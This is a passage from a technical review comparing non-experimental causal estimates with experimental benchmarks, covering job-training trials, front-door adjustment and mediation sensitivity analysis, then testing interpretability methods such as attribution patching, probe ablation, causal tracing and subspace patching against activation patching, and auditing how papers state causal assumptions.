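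A university assigned students to a remedial English course if their admission test scores fell below a cutoff. Students just below the cutoff closely resemble those just above it, so comparing them gives a fair estimate of the course's effect. On a test of written English, this comparison gave effects of 0.49 and 0.32 standard deviations, depending on which admission test the students had taken, and a trial gave 0.59. In a welfare-to-work study, control groups from different job centres in the same city had mostly similar earnings. When the centres were in different states, none of the ten adjustment methods tried removed the difference in earnings.

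The two failures relied on less suitable data. The Tennessee study had no earlier test scores for the children, and a study of school dropouts took its comparison students from other states. The reviewers blamed these weaknesses rather than the adjustment methods. The weaknesses were visible in the designs beforehand, although such faults are easier to find once the results are known. The figure of 8 out of 12 isn't a success rate for non-experimental research in general, because most such studies have neither a cutoff rule nor a well-matched comparison group.

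Ideally, the analysts wouldn't know the trial's result until they had finished, but they usually do. Anyone who tries a method on LaLonde's data today already knows the target is $1,794.

A British study of surgery for acid reflux allowed a cleaner comparison. In that study, 357 patients agreed to random assignment and another 453 chose their own treatment. Both groups came from the same 21 hospitals over the same period and answered the same questionnaires. In *Comparing the Performance of Statistical Adjustment Methods By Recovering the Experimental Benchmark*, Keele, O'Neill and Grieve (2020) applied more than 20 methods to the patients who chose, and compared the results with the trial. The methods' performance varied widely, and simple propensity score matching did worst. This kind of method had worked very well for Dehejia and Wahba, so one success with a method is weak evidence of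 how it will do elsewhere.

### A front-door estimate checked by a trial

Researchers have rarely checked front-door estimates in this way. Glynn and Kashin, in *Front-door Difference-in-Differences Estimators*, did so with another American job-training trial, the National JTPA Study. The treatment was signing up for the programme and the mediator was actually enrolling, which 42.7 percent of the men who signed up never did. Nobody could enrol without signing up. In this case, the front-door formula reduces to

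estimated effect = share who enrolled × (average earnings of enrollees − average earnings of no-shows)

The estimate for adult men was $1,375 over 18 months. Since 57.3 percent enrolled, this implies that enrollees earned about $2,400 more than no-shows. The calculation uses only people who signed up, so it needs no control group.

Complete mediation here means that signing up had no effect on men who never enrolled. An unconfounded mediator means that enrollees and no-shows would have earned the same without the programme. The second assumption is hard to believe, because men who turn up are probably more diligent, so Glynn and Kashin expected the estimate to be too high. It was somewhat above the trial's result, but within the trial's 95 percent confidence interval. They then subtracted the earnings gap between enrollees and no-shows from before the training, which lowered the estimate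 only to $1,345.

For men who were or had been married, Glynn and Kashin also compared the front-door method with ordinary adjustment, using 12 different sets of background variables. The front-door estimate was closer to the trial result every time. The ordinary estimates were too low when the variables left out earlier earnings and too high when they included them, while the front-door estimates were stable and always slightly too high.

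Their bias formula shows how a front-door estimate can be close even when its assumptions fail. In this setting it simplifies to

bias = share who enrolled × (enrollees' earnings without the programme − no-shows' earnings without it) − effect of signing up on no-shows

The part before the last minus sign comes from a confounded mediator, and the last term comes from a bypass. Suppose 60 percent enrol, enrollees would have earned $500 more than no-shows anyway, and signing up raises no-shows' earnings by $300, perhaps because it prompts them to look for work. The bias is then 0.6 × 500 − 300 = 0, so the estimate is exactly right even though both assumptions are false.

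*Front-Door Adjustment* (Fosse, 2016), a set of lecture slides, expresses the formula in terms of a hidden trait such as diligence. Ordinary adjustment is biased to the extent that people who sign up differ in diligence from people who don't. If there is no bypass, the front-door estimate is biased to the extent that everyone who signs up differs in diligence from the no-shows. The front-door method is therefore the better choice whenever the second difference is smaller, even if it isn't zero. *Front-Door Versus Back-Door Adjustment With Unmeasured Confounding* (Glynn and Kashin, 2018) makes the same case more generally.

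The second difference isn't always small. Glynn and Kashin also estimated how Florida's early voting programme affected turnout in 2008 among people who had voted early in 2006. The mediator was whether they voted early again in 2008. Everyone who did so turned out by definition, while the rest included everybody who stayed at home. Glynn and Kashin acknowledge that the simple front-door estimates were implausibly large. To correct them, they subtracted the estimates for people who had voted by other means in 2006. This left a small positive effect, but there was no trial to check it against.

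### Sensitivity analysis for mediation

Many trials randomise the treatment but not the mediator, so researchers still have to make assumptions to learn how the treatment works. In 2010, Kosuke Imai, Luke Keele and Teppei Yamamoto set out a widely used set of assumptions called sequential ignorability. It requires the treatment to be as good as random given people's background, and the mediator to be as good as random given their background and treatment. It doesn't require complete mediation, because the aim is to separate the indirect effect from the direct one. It includes the cross-world independence assumption, which no ordinary trial can verify.

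Imai and colleagues therefore proposed a sensitivity analysis, which works out how the answer would change if the mediator were confounded. Let ρ be the correlation between the disturbances in the equations for the mediator M and the outcome Y. If nothing confounds them, ρ is 0. The data can't reveal ρ, but in a linear model they determine the indirect effect for each possible value:

indirect effect = a × (s_Y / s_M) × [r − ρ√((1 − r²) / (1 − ρ²))]

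Here a is the effect of the treatment on M. With the treatment held fixed, s_Y and s_M are the standard deviations of Y and M, and r is the correlation between Y and M.

In the earlier linear example, a hidden variable W raised both M and Y. If an experimenter now sets X at random, then a = 0.8, s_Y / s_M = 1.5 and r = 0.67.

| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 0.41 | 0.40 |
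| 0.67 | 0 |

The true values are ρ = 0.41 and an indirect effect of 0.40, but a researcher who can't observe W can't tell which row is correct. She can report that the effect would vanish only if ρ reached 0.67, and then argue about whether confounding that strong is plausible. She can judge this by leaving out a background variable she has measured and seeing how much difference it makes. Bach and colleagues use this kind of benchmark for difference-in-differences. The benchmark is informative only if the hidden variables are no more important than the measured ones.

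John Bullock, Donald Green and Shang Ha argued in 2010 that even experiments on mediators are harder to interpret than they look. An intervention designed to change one mediator may also change others without the experimenter noticing. Multiplying average effects can also mislead when the effects differ between people. Suppose a treatment raises the mediator by 1 in half the population, where the mediator doesn't affect the outcome. In the other half, the treatment doesn't change the mediator, but raising the mediator by 1 would raise the outcome by 1. The treatment's average effect on the mediator and the mediator's average effect on the outcome are both 0.5. Multiplying them gives an indirect effect of 0.25, although the treatment affects nobody's outcome through the mediator.

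### Testing the front-door model without a trial

Data on X, M and Y alone can't reveal a bypass, as the earlier pair of systems with identical distributions showed. Rohit Bhattacharya and Razieh Nabi showed in 2022 that a fourth variable can sometimes make the front-door assumptions testable. In a simple case, this is a variable Z that affects X, has no other route to M or Y, and shares no hidden causes with them. If the front-door assumptions also hold, the quantity

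Σₓ P(y | x, m, z) P(x | z)

must be the same for every value of z. It represents the distribution of Y when somebody sets M to m among people with a given value of Z. Since Z can affect Y only through X, and X only through M, fixing M should make Z irrelevant.

In the linear example, we can add Z to the equation for X, so that X = Z + U + e₁. The test then measures how much the average of Y changes per unit of Z, after this adjustment, while M stays fixed. The change is 0 when both assumptions hold, 0.30 with the bypass, and −0.40 with the hidden common cause of M and Y. In each case, this change equals the true effect of X minus the front-door estimate, so it is nonzero exactly when the estimate is wrong.

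The test doesn't detect every false assumption. When the hidden common cause is combined with a bypass of 0.4, the two errors cancel and the test detects neither. The front-door estimate then equals the true effect, 0.80, but half of that effect bypasses M, so a researcher who concluded that all of it goes through M would be wrong.

The test can also fail if Z affects Y by some other route, even when M is a complete and unconfounded mediator. To rule that out, a researcher needs the same sort of background knowledge that she needed to justify the front-door assumptions. If she is sure that Z has no other route to Y, she can estimate the total effect of X without using M, by dividing the effect of Z on Y by its effect on X.

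## Do estimates made without intervening match the results of intervening?

Gradients often rank a network's components in roughly the same order as interventions do, but they can badly misjudge the size of the effects. Recorded activations show where a network holds information but are a poor guide to where it uses that information. This comparison is easier to make in networks than in LaLonde's job-training data, because the estimate and the benchmark both come from the same model running on the same inputs.

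### Two correlated activations

Suppose activations A and B each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the output is A + B. Regressing the output on A alone gives a slope of 1.8, because B is on average 0.8 higher when A is 1 higher. If the correlation comes from an earlier component that drives both, overwriting A leaves B unchanged. Raising A by 1 then raises the output by only 1, so the regression overstates A's effect by 80 percent.

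Now suppose that A feeds B, so that B = 0.8A plus independent variation. The recordings look the same, but overwriting A now also changes B, and the output rises by 1.8, matching the regression's estimate. Adding B to the regression gives A a coefficient of 1 in both cases. That is correct in the first case, but in the second it omits A's effect through B. The order of the layers can sometimes show which case applies, but a real network has thousands of activations like B.

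A gradient avoids this problem because it is computed from the network's weights rather than from correlations. It measures how fast the output changes as A changes, including any change that passes through B, so it gives 1 in the first case and 1.8 in the second. But in a nonlinear network, the gradient describes only very small changes, and a patch usually makes a large one.

### Gradients against patching

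Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate what activation patching would find:

estimated effect = gradient of the score × (corrupted activation − clean activation)

Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass to cover every component, while activation patching needs a separate run for each. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, so patching each one separately would take 2.7 billion runs.

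In an early check, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that gradient estimates for connections explained only 27 percent of the variance in the patching results and were about twice as large as they should have been. The method still found circuits better than automated circuit discovery did.

Kramár and colleagues identified two reasons why gradients miss important components, one of which is saturated attention. Suppose a head's attention to "Mary" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a score s. At s = 6, the attention is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat. If the corrupted sentence changes s to −6, the attention falls by 0.995, but the gradient estimate, which multiplies the slope at 6 by the change of 12, predicts a fall of only 0.03. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention exactly and using gradients only for what follows.

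The other reason is that a component's direct and indirect effects can cancel. If a component adds 10 to the score directly and subtracts 9 through later layers, its true effect is 1. An estimate that overstates the indirect effect by 10 percent gives 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. To reduce this error, Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, then average the absolute values of the results.

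In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching was better than the other shortcuts tested. Researchers can catch its false alarms by patching the top-ranked components, but they will miss any important component that it ranked too low for them to patch.

More recent tests show how much the error varies. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared gradient estimates with activation patching on 14 combinations of model and task. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects, then divided it by the range of true effects. They also tested a correction that uses second derivatives to account for curvature, applied in one step or in five smaller ones. The table gives some of the errors as percentages.

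| Model and task | Gradient | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, greater-than | 7.4 | 0.6 | – |
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia 410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia 410M, factual recall | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

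The correction works well when the network's output curves gently between the two activations. In Pythia 410M the patch was too large for a single step, so correcting in one step made the estimate worse. Estimates for factual recall barely improved even with five steps. The researchers corrupted those prompts with a random token, which is a more drastic change than swapping names. This can't be the whole explanation, because they corrupted the greater-than prompts the same way.

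Gradient estimates were more accurate for the ranking of effects than for their sizes. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, they identified 19 of the 20 attention heads with the largest effects. They missed L4H11, which helps detect the repeated name, because they understated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and so ranked it 27th instead of 7th.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that such errors often don't average out over many prompts, unlike the errors in job-training estimates, which roughly averaged out over many studies. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 percent of the error, and estimates for the same components were wrong in the same direction on prompt after prompt, which makes the errors partly predictable. Patching some components on a few prompts and using the measured errors to correct estimates on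 new prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79 percent on factual recall in two Qwen models. On the indirect-object task, the same procedure increased the error by 52 percent in one of the two models.

Gradient estimates can match patching results closely in one model but not in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The correlation between gradient estimates and patching results was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For instruction changes involving directions, the gradients predicted the largest positive effect in π0.5, but patching gave a negative one. Gradients are useful for choosing what to patch, but a small gradient is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter.

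### Reading a property and removing it

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property from a network's recorded activations, without intervening on the network. Researchers often test whether the network uses that property by removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether performance drops.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this ablation usually fails to remove the property. Suppose a layer stores the same value y in two places, so that its activation is (y, y), and the probe reads the first. Removing the first copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y perfectly. Performance collapses if the later layers also read the first copy, and doesn't change if they read the second. Neither result tests whether the network needs y, because y is still present. In mediation terms, the second copy is a path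 that bypasses the first.

Jiang trained small networks of five architectures, including transformers, on tasks that require tracking a state. In one task, parity, the network reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd. After ablation, a refitted probe regained its original accuracy in nearly every run.

He then kept removing directions and refitting the probe until it performed at chance or he had removed 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions. This showed that the first ablation had made essential information look irrelevant. On parity and a permutation task, removing one direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9 percent. Removing the larger set eliminated 78 to 98 percent of the network's advantage over guessing in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing equally many random directions eliminated at most 4 percent.

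Even the stronger test can miss information that the network uses. In one run on parity, a new probe performed at chance after 23 directions were removed, but the network still solved the task. Nothing bypasses the full residual stream, so the answer must have remained there in a form that no linear probe could decode.

Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to which layer matters most. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M to track how deeply brackets were nested. The probe was most accurate at layer 11, but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7, where accuracy fell by 30 points. In Mamba-130M, which isn't a transformer, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, but removing its direction there lowered accuracy by less than 1 point, compared with 46 points at layer 19. The drops varied widely between training runs, but in every pretrained model he tested on this task, the probe was most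 accurate at a later layer than the one where removing its direction did the most damage.

Researchers also use probe directions for steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the output. The best direction for reading a concept may not be the best one for steering. In the earlier example with A and B, suppose a concept raises A by 1 and doesn't affect B, while other influences still give the two a correlation of 0.8. The best linear probe is proportional to A − 0.8B, because subtracting B removes some of the noise in A. Steering along that direction lowers B by 0.8 for every unit added to A, so the output A + B rises by only 0.2. Steering along the average difference the concept makes, which changes only A, raises the output by 1 for every unit added to A.

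Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the best steering direction was closer to the average difference than the best probe was, for both truthfulness and sentiment, in three models from different families.

Steering a model with directions learned from recordings can change its behavior. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) learned a direction for correctness from 200 labelled questions and used it to steer Qwen2-7B on 617 others. Going from the strongest negative setting to the strongest positive one shifted the results by 9.1 percentage points, while random directions and directions at right angles to the learned one had no significant effect. So a probe may well find a direction that affects the model, but the probe's accuracy doesn't measure the size of that effect.

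### Tracing a fact and editing it

Researchers have also tested whether finding where a model stores a fact helps them change it. Both steps are interventions. They find the fact with causal tracing, a form of denoising that adds noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", restores the clean activations at a few layers, and measures how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns. They then edit the weights of one layer so that the model gives a different answer.

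Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared causal tracing effects with editing success for 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. If tracing located the stored fact, edits should work best at the layers with the strongest tracing effects. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. Layer choice alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

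These figures make tracing look slightly worse than it is. Edits achieved over 96 percent of the possible change on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7 percent presumably reflects how badly edits work at the last layer. But the high success rate also counts against the idea that an edit must target the place where the fact is stored. When Hase and colleagues tried a version of editing designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible, the results of the two were related, but the choice of layer still predicted editing success far better.

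Later findings are mostly similar. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that a follow-up study found the same weak relationship in other models. In an example meant only as an illustration, *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) shows that three phrasings of the Eiffel Tower's location pointed to layers 12, 16 and 20 of the same model.

Tracing does better at finding a general region. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words. Averaged over many facts, tracing and editing both pointed to MLPs in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject. The two ranges didn't match exactly, so Park and Jo chose their layers by testing edits. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared layers chosen by tracing with the last three layers of Gemma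 3. The traced layers had a success rate of 95.2 percent, compared with 94.8 percent for the last three, and did better on three of four other measures, but the last three layers are a weak baseline.

Restoring an activation and rewriting a weight are different interventions, so an accurate estimate of one's effect may not predict the other's. Tracing may therefore be accurate despite the mismatch for individual facts.

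### Front-door estimates

No study appears to have computed a front-door estimate from a trained network's activations and then checked it by overwriting the mediator. Some researchers use the front-door formula inside networks. For example, *Cross-modal Causal Intervention for Alzheimer's Disease Prediction* (2025) builds front-door adjustment into a classifier and approximates the sum over x′ with an attention operation. This use makes the formula part of the model's design, so it doesn't test whether an activation in a finished model meets the front-door conditions.

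The gap isn't very surprising, since researchers who can overwrite the mediator don't need the formula. They could still try it with a single feature of the text as the treatment and check the result with only a few extra runs.

### When a patch creates its own effect

All these comparisons use the results of interventions as the ground truth. But noising and denoising are both interventions, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that they can give nearly unrelated rankings of the same heads. A patch can also produce an effect through a route the network doesn't normally use.

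*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen when researchers patch one direction of an activation instead of all of it. Suppose a component's two-dimensional activation is (1, 0) on one sentence and (−1, 0) on another. The first coordinate depends on the sentence, but later layers use only the second, which is always 0. The component therefore has no effect on the answer, and patching the whole activation or either coordinate changes nothing.

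Now patch only the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2, from the first sentence into the second. The two activations differ by √2 along this direction, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1):

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1, when in normal use it never varies and never has that value. The difference between the sentences came from the coordinate that nothing reads. Makelov and colleagues call the second coordinate a dormant pathway.

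This can easily happen in MLPs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on what follows. Makelov and colleagues searched the layer 8 MLP for the direction whose patch best switched the model's information about which name comes first. They did the same for the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100 percent means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

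| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% |
| Best direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| Same direction without the part that nothing reads | 13.5% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |

One direction in the MLP seemed to account for nearly half the effect, but patching the whole MLP slightly improved the model's performance. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of it that the rest of the model does not use, even though that part had no effect on its own. A similar check on the residual-stream direction lowered its effect only to 127.5 percent, so that direction appears genuine.

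The same mechanism could explain why edits work at layers where tracing does not locate the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the weights. Such an edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, even if the layer doesn't store the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used, and they regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that the test can reject a sound direction, using a toy network from the original paper as an example. The network turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the third value carries the signal. Wu and colleagues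 found that only 20 percent of the effect remained after they removed the part of that value's direction that the output does not use.

That figure depends on a detail of the calculation. Removing part of the direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues patched along the shortened vector. Rescaling it to length 1, as the definition of a patch requires, restores the full effect. The same is true of the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider illusory. The toy network's output reads only one direction, so any patch along that direction has the full effect. The test therefore can't distinguish good directions from bad ones there, but this doesn't count against it in GPT-2, where later layers read hundreds of dimensions.

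Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the evidence from GPT-2. The patch that reduced the logit difference by 46.7 percent made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2 percent of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits often spread a signal over several components, and that three contributions of this size would reliably change the answer. Both positions are reasonable, and Wu and colleagues' own experiments also found the information in the residual stream and hardly any in the MLP. The −8 percent from patching the whole MLP is the most informative number about what the MLP does in normal use. The MLP could still contain a hidden path if another path cancelled it exactly, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in MLP after MLP.

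### Activations outside their natural range

The diagonal patch misleads because it produces an activation that no input would produce. Zeroing neurons can do the same, as it did with the neurons for capital cities. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, papers by Grant and others (2026) and by Makelov and colleagues explain some puzzling patching results by how researchers construct their interventions.

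However, an unnatural activation is a problem only if later layers respond to the unnatural part. In the toy network, every natural activation has the form (x, 0, x). Patching the third value from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces. The output is still 5, and for the right reason, because later layers don't use the first value and so the mismatch has no effect. Patching the illusory direction gives (3, 2, 1). The output is again 5, but now it depends on the second value being 2, when in normal use that value is always 0.

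This suggests some checks that take little extra work. A researcher who patches one direction can also patch the whole component, and be suspicious if the direction has a much larger effect. She can check whether the patched values that later layers receive fall within their range on ordinary text. Copying the whole activation from a real input keeps that activation natural, though its combination with the rest of the network may still be new.

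### Designing a proper comparison

For a fair comparison, researchers must choose the treatment, mediator, benchmark and margin of agreement before seeing the results. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, recommend that researchers making causal claims list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

For the indirect-object task, the treatment could be swapping the two names in sentences drawn at random from a fixed set of templates. The mediator could be the whole output of one name mover head at the last position. One analyst would estimate the head's effect from recordings or gradients, without seeing any patched runs. Economists can rarely blind an analyst this way, but here it only requires running the patches afterwards. Another analyst would patch the head on new sentences, using activations from each sentence's name-swapped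 version. The two would need to agree beforehand whether to estimate the noising or the denoising effect.

The comparison should also include a component whose true effect is known to be zero, as placebo tests in economics do. One example in a transformer is a final-layer head's output at an earlier position, which can't affect the word predicted at the last position because no later layer can move the information there. That output may still correlate strongly with the answer. If a method based on recordings estimates a nonzero effect for it, the method is picking up confounding.

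The margin of acceptable error should reflect how the estimate will be used. Suppose the total effect of the swap is 7 logits and the analysts decide to accept an error of up to 0.35, or 5 percent. They should then test the hypothesis that the error is larger than this, and pass the estimate only if the data reject it. That way, a small study can't pass merely because it has too little data to detect an error. If the estimate is 0.10 too high with a standard error of 0.05, the 90 percent confidence interval for the error runs from 0.02 to 0.18. The whole interval is within the margin, so the estimate passes even though it differs significantly from the benchmark. With a standard error of 0.30, the difference isn't significant, but the interval runs from −0.39 to 0.59 and the estimate doesn't pass.

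Kramár and colleagues check for components that attribution patching has missed. They assume that at least one component outside the top-ranked group has an effect of size θ or more, patch random subsets of the remaining components, and find the smallest θ that the results rule out. This puts an upper limit on any effect they missed without requiring them to patch every component separately. A researcher who decides beforehand how large a missed effect is acceptable can then judge whether her ranking is good enough for its purpose.

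## Do papers state and test their causal assumptions?

Interpretability papers rarely set out their causal assumptions in one place, and few test them. A May 2026 audit by Lin and Liu supports this, although it is small and relies heavily on abstracts. Reading individual papers closely is more informative. Some state their assumptions but test something else, and others draw causal graphs that don't match how a language model works.

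### Lin and Liu's audit

Lin and Liu looked for identification assumptions, the conditions under which a causal conclusion follows from the data. Complete mediation and an unconfounded mediator are examples. They chose ten papers on circuits, activation patching, sparse autoencoders, probing and causal abstraction, which matches a network's activations to the variables of a simpler algorithm. One person then coded each paper on four questions.

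| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract give a basis for its causal claim? | None did. Two made an explicit causal claim without a basis, and eight implied one. |
| Does the main text have a section on identification assumptions? | None did. Six discussed them in part, and four not at all. |
| Does the paper include a test that could have shown an assumption to be false? | None did. Three had a partial sensitivity analysis. |
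| Does the paper offer a validation score in place of an assumption? | Five did, three did so in part, and two did not. |

A validation score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, measures how well an explanation fits the model. Lin and Liu object to papers that treat such a score as settling the causal question. A circuit can score well even if a second route could do the same job, so a high score doesn't establish complete mediation. The two papers that distinguished the score from the causal assumption were both critiques of existing methods, including Makelov and colleagues' paper on misleading subspace patches.

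Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers, using two coders, and again found no section on identification assumptions. Nineteen papers offered a validation score instead if the coders' disagreements are settled in the paper's favour, and 26 if they are settled against it. On the lower count, all six papers on sparse autoencoders did this, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about patching have made researchers in that area more careful.

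These counts are a poor guide to the whole field. Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand and say the audit can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. Even if the ten papers had been a random sample, finding no section in any of them would be compatible with up to about a quarter of all papers having one.

The coders also disagreed often. They gave the same answer about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions for 57 percent of the 30 papers, compared with about 42 percent expected by chance. A later recoding of the same papers matched the settled answers to this question barely more often than chance.

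A more basic problem with the larger audit is that its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract can't contain a section on assumptions, so a count of zero was almost inevitable. Lin and Liu acknowledge that they did not audit full texts but still treat the zero as their most robust result. The zero for the first ten papers is better evidence because that coder searched the main texts.

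A missing section also doesn't mean that a paper tested nothing. Lin and Liu coded Wang and colleagues' paper on the indirect-object circuit as having no test that could count against its assumptions, and write that it never dealt with possible parallel pathways. But Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers, which are a parallel pathway. They also designed a completeness test and reported that their circuit failed it in the worst case. The paper doesn't state that its causal claim depends on completeness.

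### A rule for disclosure

For each method, Lin and Liu list the score that papers usually report and the assumptions that this score leaves untested.

| Method | Usual score | Untested assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Effect of the patch | The chosen components include every pathway, and the patch doesn't activate a dormant one |
| Sparse autoencoders | Change in behaviour when a feature is active | The features are the model's own units, and nobody could divide them further |
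| Causal abstraction | Alignment between algorithm and activations | The search found a real match and did not create one |
| Probing with ablation | Effect of the ablation | The information is in one place, and the ablation removed all of it |

Earlier experiments have put several of these assumptions in doubt. Leask and colleagues split autoencoder features into simpler ones, and Jiang showed that a new probe can usually recover a property after an ablation. In both cases, the doubts came after other researchers had relied on the assumption. Lin and Liu want authors to raise them first, and they propose five requirements:

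1. The abstract says whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy that supports it.
3. The main text has a numbered list of assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how the results would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it.
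5. The authors discuss what would remain of their conclusions if the main assumptions failed.

Stating causal assumptions is harder than it looks because "causal" covers more than one kind of claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts interpretability questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. It places activation patching and ablation on the second level and analyses like causal scrubbing on the third. The assumptions can still be stated briefly. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) lists the front-door assumptions, including complete mediation and positivity, in four numbered lines.

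Lin and Liu apply their rule to the indirect-object paper, which would have had to state that the circuit contains every pathway for the task, that patching doesn't activate parallel pathways, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Wang and colleagues' own results count against the first two assumptions, so the rule would probably have required them to describe the circuit as carrying much of the effect, with other heads able to perform some of its function.

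One objection to the rule is that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. Lin and Liu reply that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language, and that other authors can describe what they did. This seems right for someone who only reports how often a steering vector changed a model's answers. A second objection is that the field is too young for formal requirements. Lin and Liu answer that the rule doesn't impose any particular causal framework, and that authors would only have to write down what their experiments already assume.

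Their response to the worry that authors will paste in a standard paragraph is weaker. They say reviewers should distinguish real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones. They also supply templates for each method, but templates make perfunctory statements easier to write too.

### Reporting in health research

Lin and Liu cite econometrics as a good example because its authors routinely state their assumptions. Health researchers use mediation analysis far more often than interpretability researchers do, but they set a weaker example. Rizzo, Cashin and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies*, randomly selected 50 mediation studies published between 2017 and 2019 and read them in full, which makes their figures more reliable than the interpretability audit's.

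Of the 50 studies, 38 included a diagram of the proposed causes and effects, but only 5 stated the assumptions needed for a causal conclusion. Seven described a sensitivity analysis, and one cited a protocol written in advance. In 32, the researchers measured the cause, the mediator and the outcome at the same time, which makes it hard to know which came first. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* describes similar results from other reviews. In one, about three quarters of 174 studies included a diagram. In another, fewer than 15 percent of studies explained why the proposed pathway was plausible.

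A reporting guideline for mediation studies appeared after the period that Rizzo and colleagues examined, so their figures can't show whether such rules work.

Some health papers do what Lin and Liu ask. *Pathways through which water, sanitation, hygiene, and nutrition interventions reduce antibiotic use* reports a randomised trial with young children. The paper includes its causal graph, explains that randomisation protects the link between treatment and outcome from confounding, and acknowledges that unmeasured factors could still confound the link between the mediators and antibiotic use. It also reports a placebo test with bruising as the outcome, since clean water has no obvious way to prevent bruises.

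### Steering a quarter of the dimensions

Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026) state their assumptions in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation* but do not test the important one. They adapt a method that learns a vector to add to the residual stream at one layer. They also learn a mask that sets many of the vector's entries to zero, so that steering changes only some of the stream's dimensions. They hypothesise that a small subset of dimensions fully mediates a behaviour such as power-seeking.

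Their argument begins with the whole residual stream at a layer, which is a complete mediator by design if it includes every token position. (Their definition of the later layers takes in the vector at only one position, which would not be enough.) They then present this equation as a front-door formula. Here h is the layer's activation on prompt x, and δ is the steering vector:

P(Y | do(h + δ)) = Σₕ′ P(Y | h + δ, x) P(h′ | x)

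Pearl's formula, in the same notation as before, is

P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) Σₓ′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′)

In Pearl's formula, the value of the mediator m appears in both factors, so each value of m contributes a different amount. In the steering formula, the summed variable h′ appears only in the second factor. Those probabilities add up to 1, so the sum does nothing. If h′ could take two values with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the first factor were 0.9, the result would be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.9. The equation therefore reduces to

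P(Y | do(h + δ)) = P(Y | h + δ, x)

The right-hand side describes the output when prompt x produces the activation h + δ without steering. This never happens, because x always produces h. Doan and colleagues list positivity as a condition and consider it satisfied because the early layers are a smooth, deterministic function, but positivity fails because that function is deterministic.

The two formulas also differ in that Pearl's gives the effect of changing the input, while the steering formula gives the effect of overwriting the mediator. Anyone with access to the model can measure the second effect by adding the vector and running the remaining layers, as the paper's appendix recommends and the training procedure does at every step. The faulty formula therefore doesn't undermine the steering results, but it doesn't support the sparse mediation hypothesis either. According to the appendix,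 the formula carries over to a subset of dimensions if that subset captures all the mediating dimensions, which is the claim in question.

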